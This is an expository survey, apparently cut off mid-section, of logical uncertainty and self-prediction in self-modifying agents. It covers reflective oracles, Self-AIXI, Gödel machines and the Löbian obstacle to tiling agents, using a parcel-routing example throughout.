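# Can a system predict what changing its own decision procedure will do?

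## What has to be predicted when a system changes itself

A self-modifying system is a computer program that can change its own decision procedure, the program or rule that turns its observations into actions. It may edit a few lines of code, or build a complete replacement and switch to it. Both count as self-modification because either way a new version, called the successor, runs afterwards. Before relying on a successor, the system or the people in charge of it would like to know how well it will do. Logicians and computer scientists have studied the difficulty of predicting this for more than twenty years.

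A parcel firm might use a program that reads the day's orders each morning and returns a route for every van. The program's planning routine is slow, but the program can replace it with a faster one, whose full source code it has. To judge whether the switch would be worthwhile, the program has to predict which routes the new routine will return for each day's orders. It also has to predict what will happen once the vans set off, including how heavy the traffic will be, who will be at home, and how many customers will put up with a late parcel.

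The code and the orders together determine the routes, just as the rules of arithmetic determine the product of two large numbers that nobody has yet multiplied. Doubt about a fact of this kind is logical uncertainty, and more thinking, or simply running the code, can remove it without any outside information. Doubt about the traffic is empirical uncertainty, and somebody has to look at the roads to remove it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) draws the same line with a computer whose algorithm the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input depended on a coin toss he did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and he has not worked that out. Most practical cases involve both kinds of uncertainty.

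### The value of a switch

A short formula keeps the two apart:

EU(modify) = Σ P(o) · U(o, π′(o))

Here o is an observation, in this case the date and the day's orders, P(o) is its probability, and π′(o) is the action that the new procedure π′ returns when it receives o. U(o, a) is the expected utility of action a on such a day, and the sum runs over all possible observations. The uncertainty about P is empirical, since only experience shows how often each kind of day occurs. The uncertainty about U, which averages over traffic and customers, is also empirical, but the uncertainty about π′(o) is logical.

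The formula simplifies one from Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their formula has another term for the chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the successor can no longer be described as receiving an observation and returning an action. For the routing program, this might happen if an engineer restores last month's backup or another process overwrites the routine while it runs. In their model, an action includes both the agent's outward commands and the state in which it leaves its own code. Leaving the code unchanged is therefore one of the agent's options, and its value has the same form as the others.

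Suppose now that the old routine is worth 0.8 a day in some unit of profit, and the new one 0.9, with a single exception. Holidays make up 5% of days, and on a holiday the new routine may return a route worth −20, say one that sends the whole fleet into streets closed for a parade. Let q be the probability that its code does this. Then

EU(modify) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × [(1 − q) × 0.9 + q × (−20)] = 0.9 − 1.045q

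and the switch beats the old routine only if q is below 0.1/1.045, or about 9.6%.

The 5% comes from a calendar, and the 0.9 and the −20 come from traffic data. But q depends on code, so another year of traffic data would not help estimate it. Empirical facts do affect how much q matters. If holidays made up 1% of days, the expected value would be 0.9 − 0.209q, and the program could accept any q up to about 48%.

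The averages also hide a difference between traffic jams and the fault in the code. Traffic jams happen on some days and not others, so they roughly even out over a year. In the example, the fault is either there on every holiday or never there. With q at 5%, the expected value is about 0.848 a day, comfortably above 0.8, but no long run of days will average that. The firm will very probably earn 0.9 a day, with a one-in-twenty chance of earning −0.145. If the program can switch back after the first bad holiday, it limits the loss to that day, but it then takes 208 ordinary days at the new routine's advantage of 0.1 to recover the 20.8 it lost.

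With q at 5%, knowing in advance whether the new routine will choose the bad route would raise the expected value from 0.848 to 0.895, because the program would keep the old routine in the one bad case out of twenty. That knowledge is therefore worth up to 0.047 a day. Checking a single list of orders may well take little computation. But a firm with 300 regular customers, any of whom may or may not order on a given day, faces 2^300 possible lists, a number with 91 digits, and the new routine might go wrong on some holiday lists and not on others. (The formula still holds if q becomes the share of holidays on which the program expects the bad route.) The program can run the new routine on some of the lists, but it has to reason about the rest.

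### Why ordinary probability theory gives no value for q

Standard probability theory does not help to estimate a number like q. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the new routine, given a certain list of holiday orders, returns the bad route. Once the code and the list are written out, logic alone determines whether φ is true. If φ is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. So q must be 0 or 1, and the theory gives no way to tell which without doing the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues make this argument about a digit of π and trace awareness of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

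The assumption at fault is logical omniscience, which credits a reasoner with knowing every logical consequence of each hypothesis he considers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a very complicated device that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. Probability theory deals well with a person who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but it can't represent the uncertainty of a person who has studied the blueprint and still can't tell where the ball will come out. The routing program is in the second person's position, because it has a full description of what it is trying to predict.

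Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, described the problem in terms of cost. To comply fully with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in 1967 that the problem was entirely general and concerned logical consequence itself. He and several later writers proposed relaxing the law about implication until someone has proved the implication, which makes a q of 5% permissible. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open which number to use in the meantime, and their 2016 paper offers a partial answer, an algorithm they call a logical inductor.

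An engineer would probably set all this aside and estimate q from past rewrites. If 3 in 100 had a fault of this sort, the engineer would set q at 3% and switch. This is sensible, and Garrabrant and colleagues include it among the desirable properties of a reasoner. For example, a reasoner with no better information about a remote digit of π should give a 10% probability to its being a 7. They add that this requirement is hard to state formally. The routing example shows one reason, which is that somebody has to decide which earlier rewrites resemble this one. If the fault rate is 3% for all rewrites but 12% for rewrites of planning routines, the two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

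### Successors as part of the environment

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent and the best-known mathematical model of its kind, has no counterpart to the term π′(o). AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Its equation alternates between sums over what the environment may send back and maxima over the agent's own later actions, so every future choice enters as the best one available. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, AIXI takes it as given that its future versions will maximise expected utility. A routing program of this type would use the best achievable U(o, a) where the formula above has U(o, π′(o)), so q would drop out and the calculation would treat the bad holiday route as one that would never be chosen.

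Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like this "dualistic" because they stand outside the world they act on. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what any given game will do when he presses a button. The problem with q arises only for Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold all of it in her head. She is also made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it, and she can change those parts.

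A model for agents in Emmy's position already existed by then. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, reach it in stages. They begin with an agent that outputs, along with each action, the program that will run in its place at the next step. Next they demote that program to a proposal: the agent hands a candidate to the environment, and the environment hands back the program that will actually run, which may be a different one. Finally they let the environment do the computing as well, so that the agent has only as much time and memory as the world happens to supply. The value of a history of versions is then

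V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over every possible next version πₜ. The environment ρ gives the probability of each, in view of the versions before it. The utility function u scores the history so far between 0 and 1, γₜ sets how much step t counts, and the V on the right does the same for everything later. The whole scheme contains one maximisation, over the first program π₁, whose length must stay under a fixed number of bits. After that there are only probabilities. The agent's later versions turn up in the sum in the same way as the weather would.

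Orseau and Ring give a toy example, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells that scores 1 for every step on which a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Stray patterns drift in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial program is the arrangement of cells that keeps the heart intact longest on average, whether by dodging or by turning into something else. An agent in this framework can also, in principle, predict that its engineers will update its code. AIXI cannot, and according to Orseau and Ring, neither can the Gödel machine, a program that Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines* and that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

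The framework rightly includes the successor in what ρ predicts, but it gives no method for working out what the successor will do. The probability of the next version depends on what the present code does when it runs, so ρ already contains the answer to every question like q, mixed in with its predictions about the traffic. Orseau and Ring define the best program from outside, as the candidate with the highest value. They acknowledge that this avoids the problem of self-reference, since the winner may or may not reason about itself. They also concede that nobody has much insight into ρ, that is, into the universe. A program choosing its own successor has no such outside position, so Fallenstein and Soares study the framework from the program's point of view. Their agent has to convince itself that later versions will behave well, and it can use the same tools to assess a radical redesign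 as to assess leaving its code unchanged.

### Where the question came from, and some terms

Schmidhuber (2003) put the problem in its modern form, as one of proving things about code. Ten years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, made it a main line of work. After two workshops there, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Fallenstein and Soares followed in 2014. Logical uncertainty soon became a separate research topic at MIRI, and in the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed. More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that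 maximise expected utility, whereas the 2013 work dealt with agents that must prove their actions good.

None of these papers needed a running system, but experiments do. Many of today's self-modifying systems are built around a language model, a neural network that produces text. Such a system can change its scaffold, which is the editable material around the model: the code that calls it, the prompts, and the tools it may use. Scaffold edits leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. The system can also change the weights through further training, called fine-tuning. Scaffold edits are easier to inspect, because a person can read them line by line, whereas fine-tuning changes a mass of numbers that nobody wrote. In both cases, the weights, scaffold, input and any random draws together determine the output, apart from small hardware effects, so uncertainty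 about what the successor will do with a given input is still largely logical.

A sandbox is a closed test environment, meant to keep a system's actions from affecting the outside world. Deployment is use on real tasks, where the actions have real effects. If the new routing routine is run in a sandbox on last year's holiday orders, it returns the same routes it would return for those orders in deployment, provided it receives the same input in both places, but the traffic in the sandbox is a guess.

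## Why a system cannot always compute its own future decisions

The simplest way to find out what a program will do is to run it, and that may be enough for a single input, such as one list of orders. A general method of prediction would have to return the right output for any program and any input, including the system's own code. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no such method exists. Results from the 1960s show that even for programs with a strict time limit, no general method is much faster than running them.

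### A program that does the opposite of the forecast

Suppose somebody has written a predictor P. It takes the code of a program and an input, and returns 1 or 0 as its forecast of the program's output. (Two possible outputs are enough for the argument, say 1 for the ring road and 0 for the city centre.) Anyone who has P can then write a program C that does the following:

1. Obtain a copy of C's own code.
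2. Run P on that code and the current input.
3. Output 0 if P returned 1, and output 1 if P returned 0.

If P forecasts 1, C outputs 0, and if P forecasts 0, C outputs 1. If P never finishes, it produces no forecast and C never gets past the second step. So P either forecasts C's output incorrectly or gives no forecast, however P works inside. A better predictor may well be right about C, but the same method can be used to build another program that the better predictor fails to predict. C involves no randomness, and anyone can learn its output by running it.

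A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that the first step is possible. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, for any computable function f that always returns a value, there is a program e such that φₑ ≃ φ_f(e). Here φₑ is the function that program e computes, and ≃ means that on each input, both programs give the same result or both run forever. To get C, let f be the function that turns any program text x into the text of a program that runs P on x and outputs the opposite of P's answer. The theorem then supplies a program e that behaves like f(e), so e runs P on its own code and outputs the opposite of P's answer. The theorem also yields programs that print their own code. A real self-modifying system usually doesn't need the theorem to get its own code, because it can read its own files.

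Turing's halting problem is the best-known case. No program can correctly determine, for every program p and every input x, whether p stops on x. The proof uses a program that runs the supposed halting test on its own code, then loops forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever", so the verdict is always wrong. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies this result to decisions. Its "decider" is a machine that receives a yes-or-no problem and answers yes, answers no, or never finishes. No program can work out which will happen for every decider and every problem. Tolerating some errors doesn't remove the difficulty, because any given method must still fail on some share of cases, although better methods can make that share smaller.

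Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to almost any other question about a program's behaviour. If a set contains some computable functions but not all of them, no program can decide, for every program n, whether the function that n computes is in the set. Noson Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives this from Kleene's theorem. Let a be a program whose function is in the set, and b a program whose function is not. If a program could test membership, a computable function h could map every program whose function is in the set to b, and every other program to a. By Kleene's theorem, some program n₀ computes the same function as h(n₀). But h always maps a program whose function is in the set to one whose function is outside it, and vice versa, so the function that n₀ and h(n₀) share would have to be both in the set and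 outside it.

"Never returns a route through a closed street" is a property of this kind because it depends only on which routes the program returns for which orders. A property of the program's text, such as "has fewer than 200 lines", is not of this kind and can be checked by counting the lines.

### Programs that remain predictable

These theorems rule out a prediction method that works for every program, but particular programs can still be predictable. Lloyd's example is a thermostat with two internal states. Anyone who knows the temperature and the setting knows whether it will turn on the furnace. He adds, however, that there is no general test for which decisions are predictable.

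If the engineers know that the new routine always finishes, they could determine q, the probability that it returns the disastrous holiday route, by running it on all 2^300 possible lists of orders. At a billion lists a second, this would take about 10^81 seconds, so the obstacle in this case is computing time rather than the halting problem.

A designer can also write a successor so that nobody has to predict the difficult part. The new routine might search for routes by any method for up to a minute. A short final check then keeps the vans at the depot if the routes include a street on a list of closures or if the minute has run out. An engineer who reads those few lines and finds them correct can set q to zero for every list of orders without understanding the search. A day's income is lost whenever the check keeps the vans at the depot, and the list of closures may still be out of date,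 which is an empirical matter.

### How long a prediction takes

Lloyd acknowledges that real deciders have limited time, so he gives each one at most T steps, where T may grow with the length of its code and of the problem. If a decider hasn't answered by then, he counts its answer as no. With this limit, a general method can predict any decider's answer by running it for T steps. This leaves open whether another general method could be faster.

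Lloyd's argument uses a technique that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It starts with a table that has a row for every decider that answers within T steps and a column for every problem. Each entry is that decider's answer to that problem. A decider's code is a string of symbols, so it can also serve as the description of a problem, and every decider therefore has an entry in its own column. Suppose some program can find any entry within T steps. Then let g be the decider that, given problem k, looks up decider k's entry in column k and gives the opposite answer. Since the lookup takes no more than T steps, g meets the time limit and has its own row. But then g's answer in its own column must be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. So the lookup must sometimes take longer than T steps. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that about T² steps are enough to compute g,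 so g is slow but still computable.

Suppose a program must answer yes or no within 1,000,000 steps, with no answer counted as a no, and a predictor needs 900,000 steps to forecast the answer. A program that runs the predictor on itself and reverses the result finishes shortly after step 900,000, so the forecast is wrong. If the predictor needs 1,100,000 steps, the program runs out of time and the predictor can correctly forecast no, but only because it is too slow to be useful. Copying the code and reversing the answer also take a few steps, so the precise result is that no general method predicts every T-step program in much less than T steps.

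Lloyd's proof shows that a general method for predicting decisions must be slow on some of them, but it allows quick forecasts of many others. It does not establish anything about averages, so it does not support his claim that anyone predicting our decisions must, on average, use at least as much computation as we do. Lloyd's appendix includes an example of a quick forecast. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew every time what he would have.

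Physics has more systematic shortcuts. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, point out that Kepler's laws give the orbit of a gas planet to a good approximation without tracking its molecules. Stephen Wolfram's term "computational irreducibility" describes processes that have no such shortcut and can be predicted only by simulating them almost completely. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a machine able to reproduce the output of every program must, for most programs, go through a form of step-by-step simulation. They expect exceptions for programs with obvious inefficiencies. To state the conjecture formally, they tried several definitions of what counts as simulating a program, but they could not settle it.

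Such exceptions may matter a lot in practice, since people write programs for a purpose. For example, a program that sorts a million addresses by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons. Someone who knows that it sorts correctly can predict its output using a faster sorting method that makes about 20 million. But this shortcut depends on knowing what the program computes, which may be uncertain for a new planning routine.

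### The regress of self-simulation

Suppose a system deliberates for 100 seconds before it acts, and simulating that deliberation takes 10% longer. The simulation would take 110 seconds, so the system would predict its decision ten seconds later than it could have made the decision by deliberating directly.

The position is worse if the forecast is supposed to inform the decision, because the simulation is then part of the deliberation. Let w be the time the system spends on everything else and L the total. A faithful simulation of the whole deliberation takes 1.1L, so

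L = w + 1.1L, which gives L = −10w

and no positive length of time satisfies this. With no overhead at all, L = w + L, which works only if the system does nothing but simulate. If the system could somehow simulate itself at half the cost, 100 seconds of other thinking would make a deliberation of 200 seconds. Even then the simulated deliberation contains a simulation, which contains another, and a real machine has to break off the nesting somewhere and put a guess at the bottom. Lloyd proves a version of this for time-limited deciders that can answer questions about themselves, and concludes: "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself."

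An outside observer does not face this regress. A second computer ten times as fast finishes the simulation in 11 seconds, so the engineers can read the result 89 seconds before the system acts. They have to keep the forecast from the system, because a system that receives it has a new input and may decide differently, as program C would.

When the routing program runs the new routine on a list of orders, it is in much the same position as an observer, because it is simulating the routine and not itself. The regress returns if the program's successor will also evaluate rewrites of its own code. Simulating the successor faithfully then includes simulating its evaluation of the next version, which may include an evaluation of the one after that.

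The same problem arises when two programs try to predict each other. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other's code before choosing, neither ever chooses. Even if they did, no pair of definite choices would be stable, because the losing player could always win by switching.

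### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by letting forecasts be probabilities. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query and that answers at once, even if no program could compute the answer. An oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs, but not programs that query the same kind of oracle, and C could be one of those. A reflective oracle answers queries about programs that may query it.

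A query is a pair (M, p). M is a program that may toss coins and query the oracle, and that is certain to stop with output 0 or 1. The number p is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the query amounts to the question whether M returns 1 with a probability above p. The answer O(M, p) must meet two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 for certain.
- If M returns 1 with a probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 for certain.

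When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep the two conditions true. Each query, even a repeated one, gets a fresh random answer.

Suppose a program M does the opposite of what the oracle forecasts, so that M = 1 − O(M, 0.5). Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, M would return 1 more than half the time, and the first condition would require x to be 1, which is a contradiction. If x were above 0.5, M would return 1 less than half the time, and x would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction. So x must be 0.5, and M returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the case in which the oracle may randomise. For M = 1 − O(M, 0.3), the same reasoning shows that M must return 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7.

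Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that meets the conditions for all queries at once. The tradeoff is that the oracle can determine only how often M returns 1, not what M will return on a given run. A logical inductor handles self-referential sentences in a related way, by keeping the probability it assigns to them near the threshold.

The oracle is nevertheless enough for making decisions. Suppose an agent chooses between action 1, with expected utility u₁, and action 0, with expected utility u₀, both between 0 and 1, in a world that may contain other agents of the same kind. If a program E returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, the agent can take the action O(E, 0.5). For example, if switching to the new routine had expected utility 0.9 and keeping the old one had 0.8, E would return 1 with probability 0.55, the oracle would return 1, and the agent would switch.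 Agents of this kind can reason about each other without running each other's code, because they can query the oracle instead. Fallenstein and colleagues show that these agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads half the time.

### An answer that arrives at an unknown time

No program can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approach one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that one of these oracles is "limit computable". A function f is limit computable if there is a program φ for which φ(x, k) approaches f(x) as k grows. Each value of k gives a provisional answer, which is close to the right one if k is large enough, but in general nobody knows how large k must be.

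The construction tries tables of possible oracle answers. At stage k, a table covers the first k queries, and its entries are multiples of 2^−k. The program runs the machines in those queries for k steps, rejects any table that breaks the oracle's conditions, and looks for finer tables that extend the ones that pass. A table may pass every check up to one stage and fail later, when a slow machine returns its output.

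Many calculations also work by approximation without this problem. A program for π has a known error bound, so it can stop once it has a hundred correct digits. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives the simplest example of a limit without such a bound. One can guess whether a program stops by running it for t steps and answering 1 if it has stopped and 0 otherwise. For every program, the guess changes at most once as t grows and is eventually right. But a 0 after a billion steps may still change to a 1, and a computable rule that could always pick a stage at which the guess was right would solve the halting problem.

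Reflective oracles have the same defect. Leike and colleagues use program C again to argue that these oracles are not computable. Suppose a rule could tell when a provisional answer was within one third of the truth. An ordinary program could then work out the oracle's answer about that program itself, without querying the oracle, and do the opposite. Since such a program tosses no coins, it returns 1 either always or never, so the oracle's answer about it must be a definite 1 or a definite 0. An error of one third is small enough to tell the two apart. The program would therefore do the opposite of the oracle's answer, and the oracle would be wrong.

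For the routing program, this means an approximate oracle might put the probability of the bad holiday route at 2% after running for an hour and at 60% after running for a year, and there is no general way to know in advance which figure to act on.

### Agents that learn to predict their own choices

A system might instead learn about its own decisions from experience, as Lloyd's wife learned about his. A Bayesian agent, which starts with a set of hypotheses and reweights them as evidence comes in, can do this only if the true rule is among its hypotheses. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth", and it is surprisingly hard to meet.

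Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until somebody defects, and to defect from then on. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' expectations can be correct. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider. This is typical, because working out the best reply to every strategy in a set usually takes more computing power than any strategy in the set uses.

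With a reflective oracle, the set can contain its own best replies. Leike and colleagues (2016) construct such a set, which includes every computable strategy as well as the optimal Bayesian ones. They also show that players who do not know the game they are in converge on strategies that are nearly the best replies to each other if they use Thompson sampling, in which they draw one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act on it for a while, and then draw again. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, 2024) points out that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to the original problem, which concerned purely Bayesian players in a known repeated game, and provides one.

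An agent that predicts itself needs a grain of truth about its own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, described an agent of this type called Self-AIXI. Whereas AIXI takes its own later choices to be the best available, Self-AIXI has to predict them. It keeps one weighted mixture of hypotheses about its environment, ξ, and another about its own policy, ζ. It chooses

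π_S(h) = the action a with the highest Q(h, a)

where h is the history so far and Q(h, a) is the expected reward if the agent does a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. It then adds the chosen action to the history and updates ζ.

AIXI and Self-AIXI can choose differently when a plan's value depends on what the system itself does later. Suppose a routing program can deliver a parcel today, which is worth 7, or leave it until tomorrow, which is worth 10 if the program puts it first in tomorrow's plan and 2 if it does not. AIXI would postpone, because it assumes it will choose the best plan tomorrow. Self-AIXI would predict its choice from how it has treated late parcels before. If it expects to put the parcel first with probability 0.5, postponing is worth 6, so it delivers today. It postpones only if that probability is above 0.625. Catt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions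 Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, because each choice is at least as good as the behaviour it predicted, and it then updates its predictions on the better choice. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

The proof requires the agent's actual policy π_S to be among the hypotheses in the mixture ζ. But π_S is defined in terms of ζ, so adding it changes the mixture and therefore changes π_S itself. Catt and colleagues left fully investigating suitable sets of hypotheses to future work. Wyeth and colleagues address this with a reflective oracle. The set of all policies computable with the oracle contains a version of π_S that may choose at random. In one of their two theorems, the environment may also consult the oracle. They also correct an error in the 2023 definition of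 Q, which does not use the action being considered to update the agent's beliefs about its own policy.

The convergence proof assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that an atypical action does not, on average, lead it into situations that it handles much worse than usual. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds outside exotic cases, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown it for any combination of policies and environments.

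Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the separation between the two mixtures. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes an entire universe, including the agent, and predicts both what the agent will observe and what it will do. The agent can therefore use its own behaviour to learn about other agents that resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues, too, use reflective oracles to ensure that the set of hypotheses, which includes every computable universe, contains the true one.

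Together, these results show that an agent can hold accurate beliefs about its own future choices without contradiction. They do not provide a way to compute those beliefs, because the oracle they rely on is at best limit computable. Self-prediction is also difficult to apply to self-modification, because Self-AIXI learns from the record of its own actions, and a new planning routine has no record. A thousand days of experience with the old routine may not help predict what the new one will do on a holiday.

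### What rewriting can add

Lu's paper shows that a system cannot escape these limits by improving itself, as long as a program can carry out every revision. The paper describes a self-revising system by its complete state, which includes the code that solves problems, the memory, the tests and the code that proposes improvements. One fixed program can imitate the system's entire history by storing the current version as data, applying each change in turn, and returning whatever the last version returns. So if a self-revising system can answer every instance of some yes-or-no question correctly, a program that never changes can too. Such a system therefore cannot solve the halting problem, which no fixed program can solve, even if it also rewrites the code that proposes improvements.

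Outside help can in principle expand what a system can decide, but only while the system has access to it. If the system can query a resource E, such as a database or a teacher, the whole process can decide at most what a fixed program with the same access could decide. A finite file of past answers doesn't expand what the system can decide, because a programmer could have included the file in the original code.

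The result is sound and for the most part classical, as Lu acknowledges. It ignores running time, so it does not prevent a system from getting faster. In Lu's example, a system solves a problem by a slow method and stores each answer. The range of inputs it can answer quickly grows without end, although the set of questions it could eventually answer never changes. The routing program might also become a million times faster at checking its successors, but no version could predict every program, because the recipe for C produces a program that each version fails to predict.

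Lu's paper also shows that no general method can take the code of any two programs and produce a finite list of test inputs that will reveal whether their outputs ever differ. This holds even if both programs finish on every input, provided there is no limit on the number of possible inputs. Suppose one program always returns 0, and the other returns 1 on input t if some third program stops within t steps, and 0 otherwise. The two differ on some input exactly when the third program eventually stops. A valid list would have to include such an input if one exists, so running the tests would solve the halting problem.

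Knowledge of a program's structure can remove this obstacle. In another of Lu's examples, an unknown rule uses some of the last three binary digits of a number and returns 1 if an odd number of the digits it uses are 1. Testing the inputs 3, 5 and 6 does not identify the rule, because a rule that uses the last two digits and a rule that uses only the third from the end both return 0, 1 and 1. Testing 1, 2 and 4 shows which digits the rule uses, and therefore what it returns for every number. But this works only if the rule is already known to have this form, and no general method can establish such a fact from arbitrary code.

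## Proving that a modification is an improvement

No program can predict what every other program will do, but a self-modifying system only needs to judge the rewrite it is considering. It can sometimes do this with a proof, without running the new code on every input. The engineer in the routing example did this informally by reading the short final check. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches for such proofs by itself.

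### How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. Its problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Its proof searcher looks for a replacement program, together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The machine needs a proof of a statement called the target theorem, which has the form

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

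where u is the expected total reward from t₁ until the end of the machine's life. The theorem names a time because checking the proof and switching also take time. Once the searcher has a proof, the machine sets a "switch bit" to 1, waits until t₁ and hands control to the new program. That program may then overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

Proofs need premises, and the machine's builders have to supply them at the start:

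- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory. One of Schmidhuber's examples states that the instruction pointer, which marks the machine's place in its program, advances by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- **Starting state:** what the memory contains at the beginning, including the machine's own code.
- **Environment:** how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. These axioms can be as loose as "some computable probability distribution generates the inputs", or they can describe the surroundings completely.
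- **Rewards and goal:** which inputs count as reward, what each computation costs, and what total the machine should maximise.

The machine also needs the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. A proof only has to show which side of the target theorem is larger, without calculating either. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine may clearly be worth the moment it takes to edit the code, whatever the exact reward.

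The searcher works through short programs that write proofs, giving each a share of the running time proportional to its preset probability. If a program with probability p would need f steps to write the proof, the searcher needs roughly f/p steps. Schmidhuber stresses that the factor 1/p does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can still be enormous. A proof-writing program consisting of 100 two-way choices has a probability of 2^−100, so the factor is about 10^30. The machine may later replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher must first find the proof that allows this.

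Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", but in a narrower sense than the phrase suggests. The target theorem is true only if switching now is better than searching further, and the value of searching further includes any better program that the searcher might find later. For example, the theorem is false if waiting an hour for such a program is worth more than switching now. The new program need not be the best possible, because the searcher might never have found that one.

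The optimality theorem needs the axioms to be sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, but it assumes only that they are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Consistent axioms can still prove falsehoods, and a false target theorem could make the machine switch to a worse program.

The machine must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove is one. This does not trouble Schmidhuber, who thinks humans could not do much in such cases either. But people often adopt software because it has passed tests. A Gödel machine can use test results only if its axioms already determine how much weight to give them.

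### Approving a successor of the same design

Fallenstein and Soares reduce this design to a simpler one, the suggester-verifier agent. It has a fallback policy π_f, which gives a default action for every observation, and a suggester, which tries to find something better. After an observation o, the suggester either gives up or returns an action a with a proof, in some formal system T, that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_f(o))

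The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the default action, which can be to do nothing. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because a bad suggestion without a valid proof has no effect. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that the agent does at least as well as it would by taking the default action.

Suppose the action a installs a successor π′ of the same design, perhaps the same routing program with a better suggester. Its fallback policy is π′_f, its proof system is T′, and o′ is its next observation. To approve a, the agent needs a proof in T, which would go as follows:

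1. The value of installing the successor is the average, over all possible o′, of the value of the action π′(o′) that the successor will take.
2. If the successor always took its own default action, that average would already be at least EU(o, π_f(o)).
3. The successor's code shows that, for every o′, either π′(o′) is the default action, or T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good as the default action.
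4. If T′ proves this, it is true.
5. So π′(o′) is at least as good as the default action for every o′, and installing the successor is at least as good as the old fallback.

Steps 1 and 2 rest on assumptions about the environment and the new fallback, and the agent can establish step 3 by reading code. Step 4 is a claim about the proof system T itself. The people who built the first agent accepted this claim informally when they decided to trust T, but the agent can accept it only if it is provable in T.

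### Why the fourth step fails

Two theorems of logic rule out the natural choice of keeping the same proof system, so that T′ = T. They apply to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, goes further and states that if the system proves "if φ is provable here, then φ is true", then it already proves φ. A system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement.

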